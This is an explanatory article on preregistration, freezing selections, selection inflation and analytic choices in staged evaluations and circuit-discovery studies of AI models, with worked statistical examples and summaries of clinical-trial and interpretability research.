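# Preregistration and frozen selections in staged evaluations of AI models

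## What staged evaluations are, and what preregistration and freezing do

A staged evaluation of an AI model is a study in which the results of one stage decide what the next stage tests. Researchers work in stages because a large model offers many more prompts, layers and settings than anyone can study closely. They screen the candidates with quick tests, keep one, called the selection, and run more intensive experiments on it in the next stage. Preregistration and freezing are two safeguards for such studies. Preregistration means writing down and dating the analysis plan (the hypotheses, outcomes, tests, exclusions and decision rules) before the results it governs exist or before the researcher has seen them. Freezing the selection means fixing what an earlier stage picked, so that later results cannot change it.

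### A study of forty layers

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Suppose a model has forty layers and a researcher wants to know where, if anywhere, it represents whether a statement is true. In stage one, she trains a small classifier, called a probe, on each layer to sort true statements from false ones using only that layer's activations. The probe on layer 23 performs best, so she selects that layer. In stage two, she alters the activations there and checks whether the model's answers change. In stage three, she repeats the alteration on other tasks to see whether the effect carries over. If every stage succeeds, she has three findings that suggest the model represents truth at layer 23.

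Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a staged evaluation of this kind in the preprint *Hidden APIs in Language Models*. They looked for a compact internal code that several later computations share. They chose the layer and other settings on validation data, froze them, and only then ran the tests, which included transplanting the code from one prompt's activations into another's. They also kept all continuations of the same opening text in one portion of the data, so that no test item shared its opening with an item used to choose the settings.

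Without these precautions, the three findings about layer 23 may be much weaker evidence than they appear. The researcher might, for example, change her pick after stage two fails at layer 23. She goes back to the screening scores, sees that layer 25 did almost as well, and finds that altering layer 25 does change the answers. She may have a good reason for preferring layer 25, but she has now used stage two to choose the layer, so it can no longer serve as a test of that choice. A reader who sees only layer 25 in the paper can't tell that this happened.

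The other way doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Each of the forty probe scores depends partly on the layer and partly on luck, since some statements happen to be easy to sort at some layers. The layer with the highest score has probably benefited from luck. If stage two uses the same statements, or the same noisy measurements, the same luck raises the score again, and the second result looks like confirmation of the first. Neuroscientists call this double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that selecting among noisy measurements can make an otherwise sound analysis circular.

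To demonstrate this, Kriegeskorte and colleagues took brain scans of people who were looking at pictures and doing one of two tasks. They first used all the scanning runs to select responsive voxels (small cubes of brain tissue). Then they trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It appeared to identify both the task and the kind of picture with over 90 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 percent. When they replaced the scans with random numbers, they got equivalent results. They had split the runs too late, after using all of them to select voxels that happened to behave alike in both halves. When they selected the voxels independently, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the task effect also disappeared, while accuracy for the kind of picture fell to about 75 percent and remained significant. A circular analysis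 can therefore produce a positive result whether or not there is a real effect, and readers cannot tell from that result alone whether the effect is real. Similarly, with the forty layers, a test set protects the later stages only if it was not used to choose the layer. The size of the distortion depends on the number of candidates and how noisy their scores are.

### What a test can and cannot rule out

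Most of these studies report p-values. In the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) informally define a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than its observed value. In the example, the model is that layer 23 carries no information about truth, and the summary is the probe's accuracy. A p-value of 0.03 means that, if the layer carried no such information, luck alone would produce an accuracy at least this high in about 3 of 100 repetitions. It does not mean that there is a 3 percent chance that the layer carries no such information, a common misreading that Wasserstein and Lazar explicitly reject.

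Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. When no effect exists, a valid test at this threshold still gives a significant result, called a false positive, 5 percent of the time. A researcher who tests 40 layers, once each, should therefore expect two false positives if no layer carries any signal. If the tests were independent, her chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent, but neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the real chance would be lower. The simplest remedy for this problem of multiple comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/40 = 0.00125.

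In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found voxels that seemed to respond, because they had not corrected for the number of voxels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after that study, reports a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with its weights left at random values. The 2025 researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through it and correlated many components of each layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the 0.05 significance threshold, but the researchers do not expect them to remain significant after a correction.

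In the same demonstration, a probe on the random network also did better than chance under cross-validation, i.e. on sentences it had not trained on. A likely reason is that random weights still leave different words distinguishable, and words are enough to guess the tone of a review. Preregistration and freezing guard against luck and hindsight, but they don't show whether a probe measures something the model learned in training. A researcher could preregister such a probe, freeze its layer and confirm it on fresh sentences, and still learn nothing about what training put into the model. For that, she needs a comparison with a randomised network.

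Forking paths are the analytic choices that would have gone differently had the data looked different. A researcher cannot count them, so she cannot correct for them as she can for multiple comparisons. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish four procedures. Here, y is the data, φ is the set of analytic choices (exclusions, coding, which comparison to make), and T is the test.

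- T(y): there is one possible test, and the researcher runs it.
- T(y; φ): there are many possible tests, and she fixes φ before seeing the data.
- T(y; φ(y)): she runs one test, but φ depends on the data, so other data would have led her to another test.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): she runs many tests and reports the best, which is what people usually mean by fishing.

Gelman and Loken think that researchers commonly follow the third procedure while believing they are following the second. When critics raise multiple comparisons, researchers answer that they ran only one analysis on the data they had. This may well be true, but the p-value also assumes that they would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like. Suppose our researcher looks at her statements, decides that the very short ones are unreliable, drops them, and runs a single test with p = 0.03. If the long statements had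 looked odd, she would have dropped those instead, so the assumption is false. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, make the same argument about analyses by AI agents and cite a 2018 study to show how much results can vary with the choice of analysis. In that study, 29 teams asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players of colour, and their odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93.

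In AI work, the rule for picking a layer is an analysis choice that can change the result. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a preprint on medical question answering, compares how well probes work on textbook prose and on other styles, such as clinical notes. Its main results use the best layer for each combination of model and style. The researchers also tried a single layer per model, chosen on textbook data alone, and found a larger gap between the styles. They published both results and gave continuity with earlier probing work as their reason for the main rule. Both rules are defensible, so it matters whether a researcher chooses one before or after seeing the gap.

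### Exploring and confirming

Screening forty layers is legitimate exploratory work, meant to find something worth testing. Confirmatory work tests a claim that the researcher stated beforehand, in a way that could have shown it to be wrong. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018), in *The preregistration revolution*, argue that scientists accept this distinction in principle but ignore it in practice. The cause is often hindsight rather than dishonesty. They describe how someone who has just seen a result can sincerely believe that she would have predicted it.

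A researcher uses discovery data to make the selection, and held-out data only to test the selection once it is frozen. The same statements can serve either purpose, but once they have helped to choose the layer, they are discovery data, regardless of how the file is named.

It applies to outcomes too. Nosek and colleagues imagine a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five health outcomes, finds that one improved, and then decides that this one was the most relevant. To prevent this, a researcher names in advance a primary outcome, which will decide the main claim. Secondary outcomes are other results she examines after it. In the forty-layer study, the primary outcome might be how often the model's answers to held-out statements change when she alters the frozen layer, and transfer to other tasks might be secondary. If the answers do not change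 but one of six other tasks shows an effect, the main claim has failed, and the effect on that task can be tested in another study.

### The two locks

Nosek and colleagues define preregistration as committing to analytic steps without advance knowledge of the outcomes. In a study with one stage, this can cover nearly everything. In the forty-layer study, the researcher can preregister the rule for choosing a layer, "keep the layer whose probe scores highest on the validation statements, and the earlier layer in a tie", but not its result, because nobody knows yet that the rule will select layer 23. She freezes the result after stage one and before stage two by recording that the rule selected layer 23, together with the trained probe and whatever else the later stages will use.

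*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a preprint on whether video models internally register that they have seen enough to answer a question, shows both. In every evaluation, the researchers use the same rule to choose a layer on validation data, so the chosen layer may differ between evaluations. The rule excludes layers where the model's own answer is already easy to read off, because intervening there would simply edit the answer. They then freeze the layer for that evaluation. The frozen probe must reach a minimum score on a reworded prompt before they intervene. If it falls short, they don't lower the threshold or look for a better layer, and that configuration adds nothing to the results.

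Preregistration and freezing are each insufficient alone. A researcher who freezes layer 23 without a preregistered plan can still decide, after stage two, which answers count as changed and which statements to exclude. One who has a plan but never freezes her selection can rerun the screening with another random seed if the stage-two results disappoint her, and select layer 25 while still following her own rule. Even using both does not prevent double dipping. If she tests the frozen layer on the discovery data, the chance variation that helped the layer get selected is still in those data. Nosek and colleagues make a related point about plans that researchers register stage by stage. If an earlier stage reveals something about the outcomes of a later one, the registration loses its effectiveness. A screening stage usually does reveal something, so the later stages need held-out data.

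*Before the Choice* (2026), a preprint on what a language model's activations reveal before it makes a choice, reports all of these precautions. The researchers froze the protocol and 16 predictors, ran the model on 4,800 locked test cases and opened the results once. They did not retrain anything or change the threshold afterwards. On the development data, their main probe had scored 0.030, against a chance level of about 0.028. After a score this close to chance, researchers who were free to change their predictors would have been strongly tempted to look for a better one in the test set.

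### From clinical trials to language models

The practice comes from medicine. Drug development has long separated exploratory from confirmatory work. *Lessons from the first two years of operating a study registry* describes phase 1 and 2 studies as exploratory and phase 3 studies as confirmatory, and statistical guidance from the US drug regulator, FDA (1998), has separate headings for confirmatory and exploratory trials. US law came to require registration of clinical trials, and the main group of medical journal editors made it a condition of publication, with rare exceptions. Nosek and colleagues noted that trial registration required researchers to name primary and secondary outcomes, but not yet to submit a full analysis plan.

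Psychologists took up preregistration after many published findings in their field failed to replicate. By 2017 the Open Science Framework, a registry open to all fields, held more than 7,000 registrations. Advocates of preregistration acknowledged that their case rested more on logic than on experiments, and the evidence on whether it reduces false findings is still open to dispute.

Preregistration came later to research on language models. van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, proposed it for natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language software. They searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers, and found four that mentioned preregistration, two of which shared a preregistration of their own. They drafted questions for a future standard form, such as which parameter settings a study will use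 and how it will divide its data into training, validation and test portions. They also encouraged registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study before the results exist, but they knew of no NLP journal that offered them.

They took seriously the objection that exploration comes first in this field, and quoted Gelman and Loken, who wrote of their own applied work, "Our most important hypotheses could never have been formulated ahead of time." They proposed exploring freely and then confirming the findings, for instance by collecting a new test set or by preregistering the human evaluation of a system's output. A staged evaluation includes both steps in a single study.

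The 2021 count is now out of date. Many 2026 preprints report frozen protocols, but these are individual cases and don't show how common the practice is. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), on automatic explanations of what single neurons do, includes a plan written after a pilot on 40 neurons and before the extension to 400, with three possible outcomes worded in advance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) has a plan that its researchers registered before the models for the confirmatory test existed. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) includes a table of dated protocols that lists a null result and an experiment that never ran, both of which are usually left out of papers. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), on how similarly different models represent the world, gives the outcome of every preregistered prediction,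 including the failures. Its researchers have put the frozen plans and predictions in a public repository, except for ten files that they are withholding for now.

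## How much a reused result inflates the next one

Selection inflation is the amount by which the best of many noisy scores overstates its true value. In the forty-layer study, the researcher can estimate it before she collects any data. Suppose that no layer carries any information about whether a statement is true, so each of the forty probes has a true accuracy of 50 percent. She scores every probe on 200 statements. For now, assume that the probes' errors are independent.

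### The best of forty guessers

The standard error measures how far a score typically differs from its true value by chance. For one probe it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.54 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of the probes will score between 46.5 and 53.5 percent. The best of the forty will usually score well above that range. The largest of forty random draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) averages about 2.16, so the best probe's expected score is 50 + 2.16 × 3.54, or about 57.6 percent, which is 7.6 points too high.

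The multiplier grows slowly with the number of candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), a preprint on language models that rewrite their own instructions, gives 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. Even if the researcher screened only sixteen layers, she should expect an inflation of about 6.3 points. The inflation varies inversely with the square root of the number of statements, so to halve it she needs 800 statements instead of 200.

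She may also test each probe against chance. In a one-sided test, where only scores above 50 percent count as evidence, the 5 percent threshold is 50 + 1.645 × 3.54, or about 55.8 percent. The chance that at least one of the forty useless probes crosses it, called the family-wise error rate, is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, the same 87 percent as before. The typical winner scores 57.6 percent, about 1.8 points above the threshold.

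### Testing the winner again

Suppose layer 23 wins and the researcher freezes it. In stage two, she tests the frozen probe on reworded versions of the same 200 statements. Its true accuracy is still 50 percent, but a probe that happened to sort a statement correctly will often sort the reworded version correctly too, so the errors in the two scores have some correlation r. If the errors are roughly normal and equally large in both tests, the expected error in the second score is r times the error in the first. The winner's first score is 7.6 points too high on average, so its second score will be r × 7.6 points too high on average. At r = 0.6 that is about 4.6 points, which makes the probe's expected score 54.6 percent.

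Gu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Utility Score Framework for Dose Optimization Studies with Binary Efficacy-Safety Endpoints*, derived the same relation for cancer trials. In their design, investigators compare two doses, keep the one with the better combined score for benefit and side effects, and then estimate how many patients respond to it. If the doses are in fact equally good and the higher score always wins, the response rate of the chosen dose is too high by

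Cov(X, U) / (σ_U √n) × 1/√π,

where X is a patient's response, U is the combined score, σ_U is its standard deviation, and n is the number of patients per dose. The first factor equals r times the standard error of the response rate. The second, about 0.56, is the average of the larger of two standard normal numbers, and it plays the part that 2.16 plays for forty candidates. In simulations with a million repetitions per scenario, the formula came close to the observed bias.

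The researcher can preregister the rule for picking a layer, the rewording and the single test in stage two, follow the plan exactly, and still have about a one in three chance of a false positive. The FDA makes this point in its guidance on adaptive trials, which can change partway through based on interim results. It describes investigators who check the data halfway through and continue with either all patients or a subgroup, whichever shows the larger treatment effect. If the final test includes the patients whose results determined that choice, the false-positive rate exceeds the nominal 2.5 percent. The FDA also asks for complete prespecification, but as a separate principle from controlling errors and obtaining reliable estimates. It warns that the bias also affects secondary outcomes correlated with the primary one. When that correlation is close to one, according to *Conditional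 Inference for Secondary Outcomes Based on the Testing Result* (2025), the secondary outcome almost always looks significant whenever the primary does.

Investigators can plan a correction for this inflation, but they have to know the correlation. *Including Quantitative Benefit‐Risk Assessment in Seamless Phase 2/3 Designs With Dose Selection* reports simulations of a correction that assumed a correlation of 0.5 between patients' outcomes. When the true value was 0.8, the false-positive rate reached 2.84 percent instead of 2.5. The error is small, but the trial design had far fewer candidates than a typical screen of layers or features.

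Now suppose the researcher tests layer 23 on 200 fresh statements instead. The luck that put layer 23 first on the old statements does not carry over to the new ones, so its expected score is 50 percent and the test has a 5 percent false-positive rate, just as if she had picked the layer at random.

Pooling all 400 of her results for layer 23 would narrow her interval but bring back half of the inflation, because the expected pooled score is the average of 57.6 and 50, or 53.8 percent. Gu and colleagues show that, in general, the pooled estimate keeps a fraction n₁/(n₁ + n₂) of the inflation, where n₁ is the number of old items and n₂ the number of fresh ones. *Adjusting for treatment selection in phase II/III clinical trials* gives the equivalent rule for survival data, where the fraction is the first stage's share of the statistical information rather than of the patients.

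| How she tests the frozen layer | Expected score | Inflation | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 200 statements, same outcome | 57.6% | 7.6 points | 87% |
| Same 200 statements, reworded (r = 0.6) | 54.6% | 4.6 points | 34% |
| 200 fresh statements | 50.0% | none | 5% |
| Old and fresh statements pooled | 53.8% | 3.8 points | 44% |

Pooling leaves less inflation than the reworded test but produces more false positives, because the extra data make her more confident in an estimate that is still too high. With 400 statements, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, so the remaining inflation of 3.8 points is about 1.5 standard errors.

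### Freezing and independent data

Freezing a selection prevents later results from changing it, but only independent data can keep the noise that produced the selection out of those results. The stage-two test on reworded statements uses a frozen selection, but its data aren't independent of the data used to make that selection.

A researcher can also test on independent data without freezing her selection. Suppose layer 23 fails on the fresh statements, so she tries the layer that came second in the screening, then the third. She didn't use these statements for screening, but each useless layer she tries gives her another 5 percent chance of a false positive. If the errors are independent, her chance of at least one false positive after five useless layers is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. After all forty, it is 87 percent again.

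Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, have both protections for their main estimates but only one for their opening example. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into thousands of separate features, and the paper tests whether the features that best track a behaviour also change it when switched off. The researchers fixed their candidate features on 7,063 prompts and made every estimate on 1,755 others. In the opening example, a prompt about the language spoken in Turkey, switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd-ranked one raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the aggregate results, using a rule that required a contrast in favour of their own method. They disclose this in the caption, and the example is better read as an illustration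 of their argument than as further evidence for it.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that deliberately keeps the two protections separate. After an automated search for good prompts ends, the procedure freezes the resulting shortlist so that no new prompts can be added. It then takes a pool of items that the search never used and repeatedly splits it in two. It uses one part to set each prompt's weight and the other to score the result, so that weights that happen to suit the first part by chance don't inflate the score.

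### Candidates that resemble one another, and candidates that differ

Independent errors are an unrealistic assumption for neighbouring layers, or for forty rewordings of one prompt. A batch of statements that happens to be easy is easy for many candidates at once. This raises their scores together, so it doesn't help any one of them win, and it averages out over repeated studies. Only errors that the candidates don't share produce selection inflation. If the errors of every pair of candidates have correlation ρ, the expected inflation is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. At ρ = 0.5, the expected inflation falls from 7.6 points to 5.4, and the family-wise error rate falls from 87 percent to about 44 percent. At ρ = 0.8, the inflation is 3.4 points and the error rate is about 23 percent.

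A correlation of about one half is plausible for prompts. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 44 to 60 percent of the error variance in a rewritten instruction's measured gain was specific to that rewrite, and the rest was shared with the other rewrites. Layers are harder to summarise with one number, because adjacent layers usually have more in common than distant ones.

The example also assumed that no candidate was better than any other. When the candidates really differ, the winner owes part of its lead to merit. With independent errors, Hu and Tang's formula for the expected overstatement is

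(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where κ is the multiplier (2.16 for forty candidates), σ² is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the noise, and h² is the share of σ² that comes from the true values. With no real differences, h² is zero and the formula returns 7.6 points. If the layers' true accuracies vary as much as the noise does, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the inflation is 5.4 points. If they vary twice as much, it is 3.4.

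Selection inflation is therefore worst for candidates that passed mainly by luck. *A multi-arm multi-stage clinical trial design for binary outcomes* reports simulations of tuberculosis trials that drop weak treatments at an interim analysis. One treatment was truly 5 points worse than the control. Under the strictest rule, it reached the final analysis in only 5 percent of simulated trials, where it appeared on average to be 2.4 points better than the control. A treatment that was 13 points better reached the final analysis 95 percent of the time, and its estimated benefit was less than half a point too high. When the final analysis used relapse instead of the outcome used for interim selection, no treatment's bias exceeded 0.7 points.

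Language-model evaluations show inflation of a similar order. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) split the tasks of 14 public benchmarks into random halves, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. For the top-ranked model, the average gap between the halves was 2.38 points. A full benchmark has twice as many tasks as a half, so its inflation should be smaller by a factor of about 1.4. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, they compared 173 systems and estimate that the leaders' score of 79.2 percent is 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in that leaderboard's top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

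The largest reported inflation comes from small sets that researchers reuse many times. In a preregistered study, Hu and Tang had models propose four rewrites of an instruction at a time, keep the best if it beat the current version, and repeat this for up to 20 rounds on the same items. They then scored the final instruction on 600 held-out items. When the loop selected on 16 items, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the held-out score. When it selected on 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

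They also checked the formula against 72 rewrites that models had accepted in the first round, before any reuse. With 16 items, the formula predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and they observed 9.1. The agreement held only on average. For one task, the formula predicted 7.0 points and they observed 12.9. They did this check after the fact and with one family of models, so it supports using the formula as a guide to the size of the overstatement, but not to correct an individual score.

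### Matching the baseline to the search

Researchers usually compare a score with chance, which is 50 percent for true-or-false statements. That baseline is right for a probe that the researcher chose in advance, but it is too low for the best of forty probes, because forty coin-flippers would also produce a best score of about 57.6 percent. A fair test compares her best probe with the best of forty guessers.

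*Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) gives an exact formula for this baseline. Let F(k) be the probability that one random guesser gets at most k items right. If t guessers work independently, the probability that all of them get at most k right is F(k)ᵗ, which determines the expected best score. On a two-choice task with 100 items, the best of ten guessers has an expected accuracy of 57.5 percent.

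Suppose the researcher's best probe gets 116 of 200 statements right, or 58 percent. This looks significant because a single guesser does at least this well only about 1.4 percent of the time, but the best of forty guessers does so about 43 percent of the time.

Yauney and Mimno tested six language models on 16 tasks, in most cases choosing the best of 200 sets of worked examples to put in the prompt. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255, or 22 percent, it did not beat the score expected from the best of an equal number of random guessers. On a task that asks which film a row of emoji stands for, several models that seemed to have some ability did no better than lucky guessing. The models were fairly small, and the researchers had compressed them to make the tasks harder, so the 22 percent figure would probably be lower for stronger models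 on easier tasks.

Their formula assumes independent guessers, which makes the baseline somewhat too strict when the candidates resemble one another. For the probes, the researcher can avoid this assumption by shuffling the true and false labels, retraining and rescoring all forty probes, and recording the best score. Repeating this many times gives her the range of best scores that her whole search produces when there is nothing to find, and it preserves the similarities between layers. If she also uses a randomised network for comparison, she should compare layer 23 with the best of that network's forty layers, not with its layer 23. The ordinary baseline of 50 percent applies again on fresh statements, because she tests only one probe on them.

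### The cost of splitting the data

Fresh items are not always available. If the researcher has only 200 statements, she has to split them between screening and testing to get independent data. With fewer statements in each stage, she is more likely to pick the wrong layer during screening, and the interval around the final score is wider.

To compare two ways of dividing the statements, suppose one layer has a true accuracy of 60 percent and the other thirty-nine perform at chance, with independent errors. She screens the layers on some of the statements, freezes her choice of the best one, and evaluates it on the rest with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

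| Screening / testing | Chance of picking the real layer | 95% interval on its test score | Chance that the test then detects it | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 | 45% | ±9.6 points | 64% | 29% |
| 50 / 150 | 25% | ±7.8 points | 79% | 20% |

The 50/150 split gives a narrower interval, but more often for a useless layer. With forty candidates and a modest effect, picking the right layer is the harder part, so the even split does better. With only a few candidates, or one far ahead of the others, she could screen on fewer statements and use the rest to measure the effect more precisely. Neither split reliably finds a 60 percent layer, and 200 statements may be too few for this study. Using all 200 for both stages would shrink the interval to ±6.8 points but centre it on an inflated score.

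In one test, Hu and Tang chose a rewritten instruction using half of the selection items and accepted it only if it also beat the current version on the other half. Over complete runs with 16 items, this rule scored 1.6 points lower than simply keeping the best scorer. The difference was within the margin of error overall, but in one of the four settings it was 6.4 points and statistically significant.

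Setting aside separate items for a final check worked better. Hu and Tang scored the starting and the current instruction on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection, which removed the average bias from the reported gain. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that the smallest loops used to score candidates. Single estimates were still off by about 5.7 points, as much as a typical gain, and they calculate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred such items.

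## Which choices to lock, judged by how much they change interpretability results

Besides choosing a layer, the researcher has to choose her prompts, her measure of success and how she alters the activations, and each of these choices can change what she finds. The most detailed evidence on how much these choices matter comes from circuit discovery, in which researchers search a network for a circuit, the part they think carries out a given behaviour.

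### The choices in a circuit study

A common test task is indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom handed the ball to", a model should continue with "Anna". To find the circuit for this task, researchers treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the activations at each word separately. Its edges carry the output of one node to another.

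Most discovery methods build on activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three runs of the model. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt and stores the activations. She runs it again on a corrupted prompt that lacks the information needed for the answer, for instance because she replaced a name. Then she repeats one of the runs with a single component's activation swapped in from the other. If the answer changes, that component matters. A discovery algorithm does this for every edge, or approximates it, and keeps the edges with the largest effects.

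She has to settle at least the following:

- Task data: the prompts, their wording, and the corruption, i.e. how she makes the corrupted prompts.
- Discovery objective: the quantity that the algorithm uses to score each edge.
- Ablation method: what replaces an activation when she removes an edge. It can be zero, the average over many prompts, or the value from a corrupted prompt.
- Evaluation metric: how she scores the finished circuit. Logit difference is the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name. KL divergence measures how far the circuit's probabilities for the next word are from the full model's. Sufficiency measures how well the circuit does alone, and comprehensiveness how much the model loses without it.
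- Threshold: how well a circuit must score to count, which determines how many edges it keeps.
- Seed: the number that starts the random generator, which may decide which prompts she draws.
- Level of description: whether she describes and tests single edges, whole components or bands of layers.

Some of these choices look like technical details but change what is being tested. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation can strongly affect how well a circuit appears to reproduce the model's behaviour. In their view, the ablation helps determine which task the circuit has to perform. The level of description can matter just as much. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits with only the edges the algorithm had selected, and again with every edge leaving the same source components.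 Keeping the extra edges raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### One task, 15,840 specifications

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, a single-author preprint from August 2026, Mahale varied most of these choices together. The EU AI Act motivated the study because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and a circuit is useful as documentation only if a second competent analyst would find a compatible one.

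The study tested one task, indirect object identification, on GPT-2 small, an old model with 32,491 edges between its components. It varied seven choices, using seven discovery objectives, seven ablation methods, four corruptions, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt wordings and five seeds. Every option came from a published implementation. Two of the ablation methods ignore the corrupted prompts, so there are 22 combinations of ablation and corruption rather than 28, and 18,480 specifications (complete sets of choices). One objective crashed every time in the software library that Miller and colleagues had released. Mahale did not fix the crash, because the library was part of what the study was testing, and ran the remaining 15,840 specifications. The plan was public before the main run, with one abstract ready for each possible outcome.

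A fixed program then turned each circuit into a standard claim about where it mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 yielded a claim, and these claims covered all nine combinations of location and size.

The main outcome was the flip rate, the share of pairs of specifications whose claims differ:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1),

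where N is the number of specifications that yield a claim and n_c is the number that yield claim c. Suppose ten specifications yield claims, and five of them point to early layers, three to late layers and two to middle layers. Ten specifications form 45 pairs. The early group contains 10 matching pairs, the late group 3 and the middle group 1, so 14 pairs match and 31 differ. The flip rate is 31/45, or 69 percent. The formula gives the same answer, 1 − (20 + 6 + 2)/90, because it counts every pair twice. The commonest claim in this example holds 50 percent of the specifications. A flip rate also has to be read beside the number of possible claims: with nine, it cannot rise much above 1 − 1/9, or 89 percent.

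Mahale's flip rate was 73.2 percent. The most common claim, a distributed circuit mainly in early layers, came from 41.1 percent of the specifications. The second most common, a sparse circuit mainly in late layers, contradicts it and came from 28.5 percent. Even the plan's loosest standard required the most common claim to reach at least 80 percent. When the wording was simplified to allow only two possible claims, 39.5 percent of pairs still flipped. For the median pair of circuits, only 4 percent of the edges found in either circuit were in both.

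### Which locks change the claim

To estimate the effect of locking a single choice, Mahale recalculated the flip rate using only pairs of specifications with the same setting for that choice.

| Choice held fixed | Flip rate that remains | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% | 13.8 points |
| Ablation method | 70.1% | 3.0 points |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% | 3.0 points |
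| Threshold | 70.7% | 2.5 points |
| Corruption | 70.9% | 2.2 points |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% | 0.8 points |
| Seed | 73.1% | 0.1 points |

The choice of metric matters most, but two analysts who agreed only on the metric would still reach different claims more often than not. The seed, which determined the prompts sampled in this study, made almost no difference.

The metric affects the claim most but has little effect on the circuit's structure. Mahale attributes only 0.7 percent of the variation in circuit size, on a logarithmic scale, to the metric, and 78.8 percent to the interaction between ablation and corruption. Standardising the ablation because of its effect on structure would therefore leave the claim almost as unstable as before. But the table fixes one choice at a time, so it doesn't show the effect of fixing ablation and corruption together. That effect could be larger than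 their separate figures suggest, because their combination strongly affects size, and size is part of the claim.

The table is harder to interpret because 52.3 percent of the specifications produced no claim, since no circuit met the threshold, and the loss was very uneven across metrics. The discard rate was 0.3 percent for comprehensiveness, 63.0 percent for KL divergence, 67.9 percent for logit difference and 77.9 percent for sufficiency. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52 percent of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25 percent. The flip rate of 59.4 percent is based on pairs that share a metric, and about 77 percent of those pairs share comprehensiveness, so a researcher who locks logit difference cannot use it to estimate her own flip rate. Mahale had noticed the unevenness in a small trial and disclosed it before locking the plan.

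The other complication is circuit size, which results from the threshold rule rather than being set directly. Mahale compared the discovered circuits with random circuits of the same sizes. Pooling all sizes made discovery look worse than chance, with a flip rate of 73.2 percent against 67.7 percent for the random circuits, because a random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches every component in the model and so always yields the same claim. When both circuits in a pair had the same size, the discovered circuits flipped in 27.5 percent of pairs and the random ones in 42.3 percent.

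Even that comparison mixes very different cases, since all 2,692 discovered circuits with 5,000 edges or more yielded the same claim. Between 10 and 200 edges, where both kinds of circuit can vary, the flip rate was 34 to 58 percent for discovered circuits and 64 to 73 percent for random ones. Discovery finds something real, but two defensible analyses that yield circuits of equal size still often lead to different claims. A researcher who asks for the best circuit of a stated size, instead of the smallest circuit above a threshold, can lock the size too.

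Circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, varying how common the words in the prompts were. Circuits found with rare words had different edges from those found with common words, but each kind worked well on the other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. If Mahale's circuits were interchangeable in this way, the flip rate would reflect only which of several equivalent circuits the algorithm happened to return.

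Mahale checked this by comparing which examples each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 percent of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Weak circuits may explain some of this low agreement. About a third of the surviving specifications yielded circuits of ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, roughly the same as guessing between two names. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every larger size, so the circuits don't appear to be interchangeable. The two findings are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the discovery method fixed and changed the inputs, while Mahale mainly changed the method.

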